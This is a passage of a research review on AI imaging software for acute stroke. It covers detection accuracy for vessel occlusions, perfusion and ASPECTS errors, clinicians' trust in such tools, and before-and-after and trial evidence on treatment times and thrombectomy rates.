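*AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 31 reports and 15,708 patients in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. According to this summary, pooled sensitivity was 91.6% for occlusions of the internal carotid and M1 but only 52.7% for those of M2 and its branches, known as M3. Specificity was above 92% in both groups. The certainty of the evidence was moderate for the larger arteries and very low for the smaller ones.

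The "half" in the headline averages very different results. In the studies that Susanti and colleagues tabulated, sensitivity for M2 ranged from 13% for CINA LVO in Sweden to 86% for RAPID in Australia. Specificity in the Australian study was 68%, so almost a third of the scans without a clot triggered an alert. Ha and colleagues tested only ten M2 occlusions, of which RAPID CTA found four and JLK LVO three. The 76.1% that Andersson and colleagues measured for medium vessels is the most reliable of these figures because their study was prospective and much larger, but it applies to a product built to search those vessels.

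Some misses occur because the clot is in an artery the software was not designed to search. The one study in Susanti's review that examined arteries at the back of the brain found that CINA LVO, which was not designed to search them, flagged none of the occlusions there. It is unfair to count these misses against the program, but a patient with a clot there still gets no alert.

The harm from a missed clot depends on the vessel. Among distal arteries, the 2026 guideline supports thrombectomy only in the larger M2 branches, so many of the missed clots would not have led to the procedure. Clinicians also give early thrombolysis without waiting for the angiogram. A miss is most harmful when the clot is in a large M2 branch and the hospital has to arrange a transfer.

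### Comparisons between products

Running two products on the same scans removes some of the differences between studies, but the results still conflict. DUEL compared RapidAI's and Viz.ai's products on consecutive emergency stroke cases (1,591, according to NeurologyLive) at one Californian hospital. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Comparative AI Study Shows Merits of RapidAI LVO Software in Stroke Detection*, RapidAI's product detected 33% more LVOs. An earlier American study in Susanti's table found a sensitivity of 87% for both companies' products, but a specificity of 96% for Viz LVO and 85% for RAPID. A count of detected LVOs does not show that difference in specificity.

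Vendors publicize the comparisons that favor them, so their announcements are most useful for finding the underlying research. Aidoc (2026) reported a conference abstract from the University of Texas Medical Branch, where researchers ran its product and an unnamed competitor on 1,557 consecutive angiograms. Aidoc's product flagged 92.6% of LVOs and 92.3% of medium-vessel occlusions, while the competitor's flagged 70.4% and 17.3%. Aidoc's clearance covers more arteries, so the gap for medium-vessel occlusions partly reflects which arteries the competitor's product checked. Aidoc's LVO figure is almost identical to the one from Andersson's ten hospitals, but its medium-vessel figure is 16 percentage points higher than theirs.

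*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, describes a test of Aidoc against RapidAI in 50 patients, with detection rates of 78% and 74%. A test with so few patients could have detected only a very large difference.

Products may also differ in sensitivity because they use different alert thresholds. RAPID CTA compares the density of contrast-filled vessels in the two hemispheres and reports how far one side falls below the other. Ha and colleagues found that alerting whenever density fell below 80% of the other side detected 91% of occlusions, with a specificity of 81%. Alerting only below 45% detected 75%, with a specificity of 99%. A hospital that switches to a more sensitive product may therefore get more false alerts as well as detecting more occlusions.

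### What the same alert means in two hospitals

How far to trust an alert depends on how common LVO is among the patients scanned, as well as on the software's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 scans at a small hospital, and 10% of the scans show an LVO.

| | Small hospital, 10% with LVO | Referral centre, 30% with LVO |
|---|---|---|
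| Real occlusions | 100 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 270 |
| Occlusions missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alerts | 90 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90 of 180 = 50% | 270 of 340 = 79% |
| Share of unflagged scans with an LVO | 10 of 820 = 1.2% | 30 of 660 = 4.5% |

The small hospital and the referral centre use identical software, but an alert at the small hospital is as likely to be wrong as right. A neurologist who moves there from the referral centre and keeps her old trust in alerts will start too many transfer calls. Her colleagues there may learn that alerts are usually wrong and respond slowly to a real one. An unflagged scan, however, is almost four times as likely to contain an LVO at the referral centre as at the small hospital.

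Very high specificity largely prevents false alerts. In Andersson's study, only 8% of scans showed an occlusion, yet 94% of alerts were correct. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of 90%, the software would have raised 258 false alerts instead of 11, and only 41% of its alerts would have been correct.

Hospital averages also matter less once a clinician has examined the patient. Before the angiogram, a neurologist might put the chance of an LVO at 60% for the 71-year-old woman who cannot speak or move her right arm. An alert from the same 90/90 software would raise that to 93%. No alert would lower it to 14%, which is still far too high to stop looking. For a dizzy patient with a 2% chance, an alert would raise it only to about 16%.

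The negative likelihood ratio is the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds of disease, so a ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. Yesil reports a ratio of 0.50 for M2 and M3 clots, so a patient with a 50% chance of having one still has a 33% chance after the software finds nothing. He advises clinicians to treat negative results for these clots as uninformative, which slightly overstates the case because a negative result still halves the odds.

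Susanti and colleagues are also too pessimistic about ruling out LVOs in general. They pooled a ratio of 0.14 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) and called it non-significant. But the whole interval is well below 1, so by their figures a missing alert makes an LVO much less likely. A missing alert still can't exclude an LVO in a patient whose symptoms point strongly to a blocked artery.

### Which mistaken alerts a clinician can catch

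False alerts are easier to notice than missed blockages, because an alert prompts someone to check the angiogram. Ha and colleagues had a neuroradiologist review every mistake made by either product. Of RAPID CTA's 13 false alerts, five came from conditions that resemble a clot, mainly severe narrowing of an artery, and three came from technical problems. The neuroradiologist could find no plausible cause for the other five. The person reading the scan can usually reject a false alert without knowing its cause, by following the vessel and seeing that contrast continues past the suspected blockage.

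An alert can also correctly identify an occlusion in a patient who is not having an acute stroke. Four of the 53 patients whom the experts classed as having an LVO had long-standing occlusions and no acute stroke. The angiogram may not show how old an occlusion is, so clinicians have to compare the scan with the patient's symptoms and any older scans.

Missed clots are harder to catch because nothing prompts a second look. Each product missed nine occlusions, mostly short clots or clots in small branches where collateral arteries had refilled the vessel beyond the blockage. Experts found these on thin slices of the angiogram, with help from perfusion maps that showed poorly supplied tissue in the matching territory. An emergency physician working from a compressed preview at night has little chance of finding them.

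Six of the nine misses were the same for both products, and all six were in M2. If the programs' errors had been independent, they would have shared one or two. RAPID CTA missed these six even though it follows a rule that engineers can state, so making JLK LVO's neural networks readable would probably not have prevented the misses. The overlap also makes a second program a weak check on the first, because the same well-filled vessels may cause both to find nothing.

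### Errors in core and penumbra volumes

Perfusion software has no simple error rate, because no scan shows the true core at the moment of imaging. Its errors do have recognizable causes. Some leave visible signs on the images, but a clinician can notice others only by comparing the estimated volume with the patient's history.

Contrast timing is one of the more common causes of error. If the scanner stops before the contrast has washed through, the curves for tissue that receives blood late are cut off, and the software can misjudge flow and delay. In a 46-second scan, contrast that takes 25 seconds to reach the brain leaves only 21 seconds for the curve to rise and fall. Heart failure or a narrowed neck artery can cause such a delay. The coloured map may look normal, but the fault is obvious on the graph of the arterial and venous curves, which should rise and then return close to their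 starting level. Clinicians who see only the summary image on a phone will miss it.

Head movement makes the software compare different pieces of tissue as if they were one. A voxel beside the skull may contain brain in one image and bone in the next, which produces a false curve. Programs correct small shifts but work less well when the head turns far or the movement blurs an image. A clinician can often recognize the result, since false patches tend to lie along the skull or scatter across both hemispheres, whereas a blocked artery damages the area it feeds. The clinician can then confirm the suspicion with the movement graph, if the product provides one.

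An old stroke can make the software overestimate or underestimate new damage. Scar tissue has little blood flow, so the software may add it to the new core. Some programs use the opposite hemisphere as their standard of normal flow, and an old stroke there can lower that standard, making new damage look milder than it is. Clinicians can usually spot the problem on the plain CT, because an old infarct is dark and well defined, and the brain around it has often shrunk.

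Very early scans can overstate the core, and the error is not visible on the perfusion images. The software labels tissue as core when its flow falls below a cutoff, but low flow takes time to kill cells. Soon after onset, tissue may have almost no flow and still recover if a specialist reopens the artery quickly. Radiologists call the overestimate a ghost core. Suppose a man reaches the scanner 50 minutes after his symptoms began, and the software reports a 60 mL core while his plain CT looks normal. The measured flow may be accurate, so the neurologist can catch the error only by comparing the reported volume with the time since onset and the normal CT. Refusing him treatment because of the 60 mL estimate would be a serious mistake.

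The opposite error occurs when an artery has partly reopened by itself. Blood returns to tissue that has already died, so the flow map looks healthy and the software underestimates the core. Here, too, the plain CT is the best check if enough time has passed for the dead tissue to darken.

A clinician also can't tell from one program's map that another program would disagree, because each map can look clean on its own. The disagreement shows up only when both programs are run on the same scan, which few teams will do during an emergency. When a patient is transferred, however, the second hospital may process the first hospital's scan with a different program.

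Programs also disagree on whether there is a perfusion deficit at all. RapidAI announced a 2025 conference abstract in which its perfusion program detected 109 medium-vessel occlusions, or 93% of those present, among 1,122 eligible cases. The researchers told Diagnostic Imaging (*CT Perfusion Study Shows Enhanced Detection of Medium Vessel Occlusions*) that the number of occlusions Viz.ai's program missed could delay diagnosis and treatment.

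Measurements from the plain CT may eventually provide a better cross-check on the core. Brainomix (2026) announced an abstract on 146 patients in whom thrombectomy or other treatment had restored blood flow. These patients are a sensible group to study because the infarct should stop growing once blood returns. Volumes that the company's software calculated from plain CT tracked the final infarct more closely than perfusion estimates did. But the company was describing its own product, and a closer association does not show that the volumes are accurate in millilitres.

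### Errors in automated ASPECTS

Automated ASPECTS depends on small differences in brightness between the two sides of a plain CT. The software can score a difference as damage when it comes from a tilted head, movement, a noisy scan, an old infarct or the patchy white-matter changes common in older patients. In the first hours, it may also score a damaged region as normal because the damage is not yet visible. A radiologist who can see which regions lost points will generally recognize an old infarct or a tilted head.

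Subtle early damage is harder to judge, because experienced readers often disagree about it by a point or more. If the software gives 5 and the neurologist counts 6, she can't assume that the software is wrong, and the images may not show which score is right. The class 1 recommendation for thrombectomy covers an 82-year-old who arrives ten hours after onset if his score is 6 but not if it is 5, because he is over the age limit for scores of 3 to 5.

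## What do clinicians say makes them trust or distrust a model?

A neurologist who counts an ASPECTS of 6 when the software gives 5 has to decide how much to rely on the software's score. Researchers have mostly studied such judgments through interviews with clinicians and questionnaires. Few of these studies concern stroke, and the most detailed recent ones come from emergency and intensive care.

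### What stroke professionals, survivors and relatives want

The fullest account from stroke medicine is *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 14 health professionals who specialized in stroke, 14 stroke survivors and 6 relatives in Germany and Switzerland. Only seven of the professionals were physicians. The rest were physiotherapists, neuropsychologists and an occupational therapist, so many of the professionals' answers concern rehabilitation. The interviews took place between September 2019 and February 2020. No participant mentioned any direct experience of medical AI, so their answers are expectations.

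The interviewers asked participants about stroke care and what they understood by AI, then presented a short description of decision support software being used on a fictional patient. Amann and colleagues had an opaque neural network in mind for the software. The interviewers did not correct misunderstandings, and they prompted participants who raised no ethical issues to consider some.

Participants had very different software in mind. Amann and colleagues sorted their descriptions into four roles, and many participants described more than one.

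| Role of the software | Professionals (of 14) | Survivors (of 14) | Relatives (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative: gathers and shares patient data | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Assistive: offers options for the clinician to weigh | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Advisory: makes a recommendation that the clinician must actively reject | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Autonomous: acts without the clinician being able to step in easily | 9 | 8 | 4 |

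These counts show what participants could imagine, but few thought autonomous systems were realistic in the near future. They hoped for more modest software that would point out something a clinician had overlooked, or give a second opinion at night or when experienced staff were scarce. All three groups also wanted a patient's records to be available wherever treatment took place, which some participants noted does not require AI.

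Professionals described a wider range of roles than survivors and relatives did. Survivors and relatives talked mostly about life after a stroke, including disputes with insurers, getting dressed and returning to work, and did not expect AI to change much of it. Survivors in particular stressed how much it had helped to talk to someone who understood.

Opinions on whether to tell patients about the software did not split clearly by group. One professional wanted doctors to explain how reliable a prediction is, much as they explain a drug's side effects. A relative wanted explicit consent that patients could withdraw. But one survivor thought patients should have no more say over a doctor's software than over the doctor's reading, and others worried that too much information would overwhelm people in the acute phase.

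Most participants agreed that decisions should stay with clinicians and patients, and that a person should always be able to correct the output. They also placed responsibility with the clinician, though some would hold a developer responsible for a malfunction. Several doubted that the power to override would be enough, fearing that clinicians might begin to second-guess themselves or hesitate to challenge software presented as an adviser. Some participants thought clinicians needed at least a basic understanding of the system, while others pointed out that clinicians already use tools they cannot inspect.

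### What users of stroke software report

Clinicians who have used a product have more specific complaints. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-year trial of an LVO detector at a Dutch academic stroke centre. Its three surveys of radiologists and trainees each drew 17 to 22 responses from a team of about 40. In the last round, users rated the tool 7.2 out of 10 for ease of use but only 3.8 for how much they would miss it. Their confidence in diagnosing occlusions averaged 7.9 in every round, although the hospital had bought the tool partly to raise it. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, was −56%.

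Some of this dissatisfaction was justified, because the tool found 31 of 34 M1 occlusions but only 19 of 38 M2 occlusions. Some may have come from users expecting it to find clots at the back of the brain, which it was not designed to do. Its sensitivity was 69% for the arteries it covered, but 51% if those clots were counted. Users also had to open the results in a separate browser application. The department stopped using the tool, citing its sensitivity, its fluctuating use, the survey answers and the price.

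American neuroradiology departments have similar complaints. In *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), 81% of departments reported using AI, mainly for stroke. They described its performance as variable and worried about accuracy and false positives. The main barriers to adoption were cost, integration difficulties and limited evidence that the tools work, and did not include lack of explanation.

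Clinicians do rate explanation highly when researchers ask about it directly. Ward's *How do clinicians perceive use of AI to triage brain MRI?* reports a British survey from early 2024 of 133 neuroradiologists, general radiologists and neurologists. Of these, 82% thought a tool that prioritizes brain MRI scans should give its reasoning, rating this as important. Only 18% felt confident that AI tools were effective, and 61% had never used one in practice. Neurologists had less confidence in the proposed tool than neuroradiologists did, possibly because they had less experience of imaging AI. The two surveys are compatible, since hardly anyone will call explanations unimportant, but a department may still reject a product on other grounds.

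New Zealand's stroke clinicians are more enthusiastic. For *Artificial Intelligence assisted imaging interpretation in acute stroke*, Hornblow, Kang and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 69 lead stroke clinicians, who could forward it to colleagues, and analysed 51 responses. About 95% of those who answered the question expected AI to shorten treatment delays outside working hours. Respondents ranked perfusion maps with core and penumbra volumes as the most important feature, even though manufacturers keep parts of the method for calculating those volumes secret. Respondents could find the volumes useful without trusting them, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. None of these surveys targeted neurointerventionists.

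Clinicians may also judge a model by whether its results reflect well on their own practice. Allen, James and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Clinical Pathway Simulation and Machine Learning to Identify Key Levers*, trained models on English and Welsh audit records to predict which patients each hospital would treat with thrombolysis. They then interviewed 19 clinicians about using the results as feedback. Clinicians from hospitals with high thrombolysis rates were generally positive, while those from hospitals with low rates were more cautious and tended to attribute their rates to differences in their patients. The simulations gave this explanation some support, since large differences between hospitals remained after every modelled improvement. Clinicians also asked for the probability that a patient would benefit from the drug or be harmed by it, which the models did not provide.

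### Emergency and intensive care

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care. Of the respondents, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating patient, and 44% each for a critically ill patient and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. A person with a suspected stroke most resembles the undiagnosed emergency patient.

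Of the respondents, 79% said that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the two questions cannot establish that, because a clinician might value an explanation and still doubt the product after reading it. The same percentage, 79%, agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk.

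The interviews add some detail about what clinicians mean by transparency. Darla and colleagues showed participants pairs of mock alerts that proposed changing the intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert they could choose to open, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI. Seven chose a longer alert that gave the rationale and linked to the supporting study. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so the votes do not show which differences mattered.

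Five of the interviewees also worked through a case of septic shock, and their answers were somewhat at odds with the survey. They saw little use for AI in routine steps such as the first fluids, but were more open to it for harder decisions later, provided they trusted the data. Clinicians may want AI help most in the cases where they trust it least. In stroke, that would mean more interest in software for a borderline late thrombectomy than for a clear M1 occlusion two hours after onset, though nobody has asked stroke teams to compare the two.

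### When explanations contradict each other

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. To find out how clinicians react, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They showed participants a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early warning system. Under each alert were two lists of the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction, one from each explanation method.

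The prediction was right for both example patients. For the first, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The contradiction did not much trouble the participants. They treated the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, which they would have done whichever list was correct. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Some found explanations helpful in complex cases or for junior staff, and three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people.

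That tolerance may not carry over to a decision about treatment. Rahman and colleagues tested only correct alerts, but in practice a clinician does not know whether an alert is correct, and conflicting reasons might be her only warning that it is not. Examining a patient unnecessarily also does little harm. Suppose a model gives a stroke patient a 16% chance of living independently, and one method attributes this mainly to the patient's age while the other attributes it mainly to her deficit. The difference matters to a neurologist deciding whether to withhold thrombectomy, because she may have good reason to think that age is misleading in this patient.

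Participants also preferred the explanation that matched their own reasoning. A senior neonatal doctor said that one of the methods made more sense because it fitted their "ground truth". But a plausible explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its output. If the network had relied on something irrelevant, an accurate explanation would look strange to a clinician.

### How the reasons compare

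Agreement with their own judgment is one of the reasons clinicians give most often for trusting a model, and 12 of Rahman's 14 participants raised it. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who read chest X-rays described forming their own view before consulting the software. They felt reassured if it agreed and looked again if it didn't. This routine is sensible, but not everyone follows it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a German study by Jussupow and colleagues of 14 radiologists who used a stroke AI system. Some evaluated the results whether or not they agreed with them, some used the system more when it confirmed their findings, and others found no benefit in it. Software can correct a mistaken reading only by disagreeing with it,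 so a radiologist who trusts the software only when it agrees won't benefit from its corrections.

Track record is a better basis for trust, and 11 of Rahman's participants mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how predictions turned out. Personal experience accumulates slowly, though. If a neurologist sees 20 angiograms a month and 10% show an LVO, she would see two LVOs a month. Software that misses one in ten would miss one of hers about every five months, and she would learn of it only if someone else found the clot. She also needs her hospital's figures on how the software performs.

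Endorsement by colleagues came up less often in Rahman's interviews, where two participants mentioned opinion leaders and nine mentioned evidence and clinical usefulness. It may matter more in stroke care because patients pass between teams. In *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, 24 ambulance workers in Norway and Sweden tried an AI tool on simulated stroke cases and said that others involved in the patient's care would have to trust it too. Who endorses the tool also matters. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) found high trust in institutions but low trust in commercial AI companies among Norwegian patients and clinicians in neurophysiology, the specialty that records electrical activity in nerves and the brain.

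Clinicians want to be able to override a model because they are accountable for the final decision. Overriding its output is harder when other clinicians can see it too. One junior doctor in Rahman's study said that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinicians, because people will always trust data over someone's intuition. An emergency physician who doubts a model's estimate of a 74 mL core may still have to argue against it on the phone with the thrombectomy centre.

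Explanation receives the most unanimous support in surveys. All 57 of Darla's respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but clinicians often use "transparency" to mean evidence that the software works. In the British MRI survey, confidence rose when respondents considered the number of training cases, the model's performance and its validation on unseen data, and the Emory interviewees wanted a link to a study. A heat map would not provide this kind of evidence. The evidence also does not explain why a model flagged a particular scan, so a manufacturer could provide it for a network that nobody can interpret.

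### What stated attitudes say about behaviour

Surveys and interviews can identify what clinicians dislike about a product and what they would ask its manufacturer. They are weaker evidence of whether clinicians would rely on it, especially when the software is hypothetical. Darla's participants judged mock alerts, Rahman's looked at a desktop prototype, and Amann's imagined software they had never used. The 79% who worried about overreliance may have been worried about their colleagues rather than themselves.

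Clinicians' attitudes toward AI sometimes differ from their experience of using it or its effect on their performance. Kuo and colleagues summarize interviews by Henry and colleagues with 20 American doctors and nurses whose hospital used AI to detect sepsis. These clinicians were generally willing to trust the AI without fully understanding it, despite the near-universal demand for transparency. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software for detecting lung nodules on chest X-rays improved radiologists' accuracy, but the radiologists saw no added value in it.

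One professional in Amann's study insisted that responsibility always lies with the doctor, but also described relying on a monitoring program that looks for irregular heart rhythms. This participant never checked the program's output, had no way to do so, and knew of no case in which it had missed anything.

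## What do stroke teams do with the software in practice?

Hospitals that install a product can compare treatment times and treatment rates with and without it, rather than rely on clinicians' stated attitudes. These comparisons measure the effect on the whole stroke service but rarely include data on what an individual clinician did with a particular output.

### The Houston trial

The strongest evidence on LVO alerts comes from four comprehensive stroke centres (hospitals that perform thrombectomy) in and around Houston, Texas. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared treatment there with and without Viz.ai's product between January 2021 and February 2022.

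The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and the hospitals switch it on one after another in random order. They feared that randomizing individual patients would leave staff unsure whether an alert was coming, which could harm care. The first hospital switched after about four months, and the others followed six weeks apart. This design lets researchers compare each hospital's results before and after the switch, and use the hospitals still waiting to check whether care was improving anyway. The order was random except that the researchers put the academic centre last, to give its many trainees time to prepare.

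All four hospitals sent their CT angiograms to the company's servers from the start, but staff at each hospital received no alerts until its activation day. From then on, they had a phone application that notified them of a suspected LVO, displayed the angiogram and let them discuss the patient in a secure group chat. Sending and analysing a scan took less than five minutes on average.

The hospitals performed thrombectomy on 443 patients during the trial. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues excluded 158 who had come from other hospitals, 39 who had strokes while already in hospital, and 3 who were taking part in trials of thrombectomy for large cores. That left 243 patients, 140 from before the alerts began and 103 from after.

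| Measure | Before alerts | After alerts | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to groin puncture, median | 100 min | 88 min | −11.2 min (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| Start of CT to start of thrombectomy, median | 85 min | 72 min | −9.8 min (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Arrival to thrombolysis, median | 30 min | 28 min | −3.5 min (−9.1 to 2.2) |
| Hospital stay, median | 7 days | 6 days | −0.4 days (−2.6 to 1.7) |
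| Independent at 90 days | 32% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |
| Died | 31% | 13% | None reported |

Almost all the time saved fell between the CT scan and the start of the procedure, where an alert could make a difference. Thrombolysis, which does not depend on the angiogram, did not speed up significantly. Also adjusting for the month of the trial left the gain at about 11 minutes but widened the confidence interval to 0.5 to 22 minutes. With only four hospitals, even that interval may be too narrow. The software probably saved time, but the true saving could be much smaller or larger than 11 minutes.

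Saving 11 minutes would give an average patient treated early about two more months of healthy life, according to the estimate from Almekhlafi's pooled trials. A trial of 243 people is far too small to detect a benefit of that size, and its result for independence at 90 days is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

The fall in deaths, from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103, is hard to attribute to the software. That is nearly 19 fewer deaths per 100 patients, far more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly prevent. The later group had fewer clots in the internal carotid artery (13% against 21%) and slightly less early damage on CT, although more of them were disabled before the stroke. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues offer no firm explanation, and chance may have contributed.

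The four hospitals also belong to one health system and share stroke protocols, and some physicians worked at several of them. Their baseline time of 100 minutes was typical, matching the median in a study of 231 American hospitals. A much faster hospital may have less to gain.

### Alerts and messages arrived together

The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the image analysis. Each hospital got the alert, the mobile image viewer and the group conversation on the same day, after the company's representatives had trained the staff on site for two days. A hospital could have the viewer and the conversation without the algorithm. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which thrombolysis became faster once staff had to report treatment times widely by pager. They suggest the Houston teams may likewise have worked faster because colleagues could follow each case.

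The alert could also save time even if no one trusts it. A neurologist might open the angiogram as soon as her phone buzzes and find the blockage herself, so that she starts earlier but still bases her decision on her own reading. In many cases the alert reached the Houston teams before the angiogram appeared on the hospital's usual viewing system, so the application may have helped partly by delivering the images sooner.

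A follow-up analysis suggests that communication through the application matters. In *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, Ebirim, Le and colleagues studied 101 of the Houston patients and measured how much each hospital used the application. Each additional comment per patient was associated with a further 2.6-minute reduction in the time from arrival to groin puncture (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1), but the number of users per patient made no detectable difference. A hospital where everyone had installed the application but few people wrote in it would therefore probably gain little.

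That analysis compares only four hospitals, and the one with the most comments, a median of 5.8 per patient, was the academic centre that the researchers had deliberately activated last. Teams that comment more may be better organized in other ways, so telling staff to write more comments might not make them faster. The number of comments also doesn't show whether staff relied on the software, since "Patient on the way to the angio suite" and "I don't see a clot" each count as one.

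### Treatment rates and transfers

Treating the same patients faster is a different benefit from treating patients the team would otherwise have missed. Sheth (2023), of the Houston group, reported in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* that the software and team messaging did not significantly change the proportion of LVO patients who received thrombectomy. Viz.ai's one-sentence summary of the study gives no figures, so a modest rise or fall remains possible. Comprehensive stroke centres have specialists reading angiograms at all hours, so few large clots are left for an alert to catch.

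Smaller hospitals have more room for improvement. The main trial excluded transferred patients, although they made up more than a third of those treated. A Houston study compared 80 patients transferred from seven smaller hospitals before the software with 35 transferred afterwards. The review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* puts the median reduction in time at the first hospital at 77 to 106 minutes. That reduction would matter far more than the 11 minutes in the trial, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with a small later group. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* reports a smaller gain from another American study, by Field and colleagues, in which transfers from outlying hospitals took 37 minutes less once those hospitals had Viz.ai's product.

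### The English evaluation

The largest evaluation, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole of England. It used the national stroke audit, which recorded 452,952 admissions to 107 hospitals between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals introduced Brainomix software as part of the evaluation, and 20 of these were primary stroke centres, most of which cannot perform thrombectomy.

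At the 26 hospitals, the share of stroke patients who received thrombectomy rose from 2.3% before the software to 4.6% afterwards. At the other 81, it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7%, so the software and everything that came with it might account for roughly 9 extra procedures per 1,000 stroke patients. That estimate may be too high, because the hospitals were not chosen at random and those that joined may have been keener to improve. But 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using AI software by the end of the later period, which would hide part of any benefit.

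Since 2021 the audit has also recorded whether clinicians used AI software on each patient's scans. After the 26 hospitals had introduced it, 5.9% of patients reviewed with the software had thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of those reviewed without it. The odds ratio for thrombectomy with the software was 1.57 after adjusting for age, stroke severity, earlier disability and other factors, and 1.29 (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.58) when the two groups were weighted to make them more alike.

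Much of this difference seems to have arisen because clinicians ran the software mainly on patients they already considered candidates for treatment. Among patients reviewed with the software, 17.7% received thrombolysis, against 9.0% of the others. If the software had caused this gap, the hospitals' overall thrombolysis rate should have risen after they adopted it, but the rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, in step with a fall at the comparison hospitals. The patients reviewed with the software also had more severe strokes and less disability beforehand, and the adjustment did not include whether a large artery was blocked. The thrombectomy comparison has the same weakness.

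Selection probably affects the transfer times too. Patients whose scans went through the software left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes, compared with 192 minutes for the rest. All the patients in both groups had thrombectomy, which makes the groups more alike, but clinicians who recognized a stroke late may also have been less likely to send the scan to the software. In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital.

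Four of the evaluation's authors, including one of the two joint last authors, work for Brainomix, although an independent body and clinicians outside the company ran the analyses. Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison in England with a control group without AI support. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that AI decision support was extended to every stroke centre there in summer 2024.

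### Newer evaluations, and what before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Results have been weaker in stroke networks where a remote specialist already sees patients by video. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Support Software for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Smith, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared three months before and three months after the Mayo Clinic made Brainomix software available to the neurologists who cover 17 mostly rural hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Among patients who might have been eligible, thrombolysis rose from 26.6% to 35.0%, which could be due to chance, and thrombectomy stayed at 31%. Time to thrombectomy was 156 minutes before and 157 after.

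The study was small, with only 35 thrombectomies among eligible patients in six months. Hospitals also usually called the neurologist before the scan, so she already knew about the patient when the software finished its analysis, and an alert could add little. Neurologists' diagnoses did not become more accurate either. Before the software was introduced, they identified 82% of patients whose final diagnosis was a stroke or a transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself), and afterwards they identified 79%.

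*CATalyze-AI* tested a different product, Methinks, at two hospitals that refer patients to one thrombectomy centre, with remote neurologists making the transfer decisions. Among 265 patients, the time from arrival to the transfer request, the study's main outcome, did not change. The time from scan to request fell by 7 minutes, and the time from arrival to groin puncture fell by 31 minutes. Most of that 31-minute reduction must have come after the request, for example during the ambulance transfer or preparation at the receiving centre. The alert could have contributed by letting the centre prepare earlier, but many changes unrelated to the software could also have reduced the time.

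Gains are larger in hospitals that treat many patients or started out slower. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* followed 970 thrombectomy patients at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden. The median time from plain CT to groin puncture fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning to use Brainomix software, and then to 35. In *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke*, software that checks the plain CT for signs of an LVO was associated with a 30-minute reduction in the time from arrival to thrombectomy.

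All of these studies compare one period with another, so their results include the effects of anything else that changed between the periods. American hospitals have strong reasons to speed up treatment with or without the software, because stroke-centre certification takes account of the time from arrival to thrombectomy. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared patients treated in the two years before a hospital adopted Viz.ai's product with those treated in the two years after. Staff turnover, new equipment, the pandemic and other improvement projects could all have changed treatment times over those four years. In England, a simple before-and-after study of the 26 hospitals would have attributed the entire doubling of thrombectomy to the software, including the part of the rise that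 also occurred at hospitals outside the evaluation.

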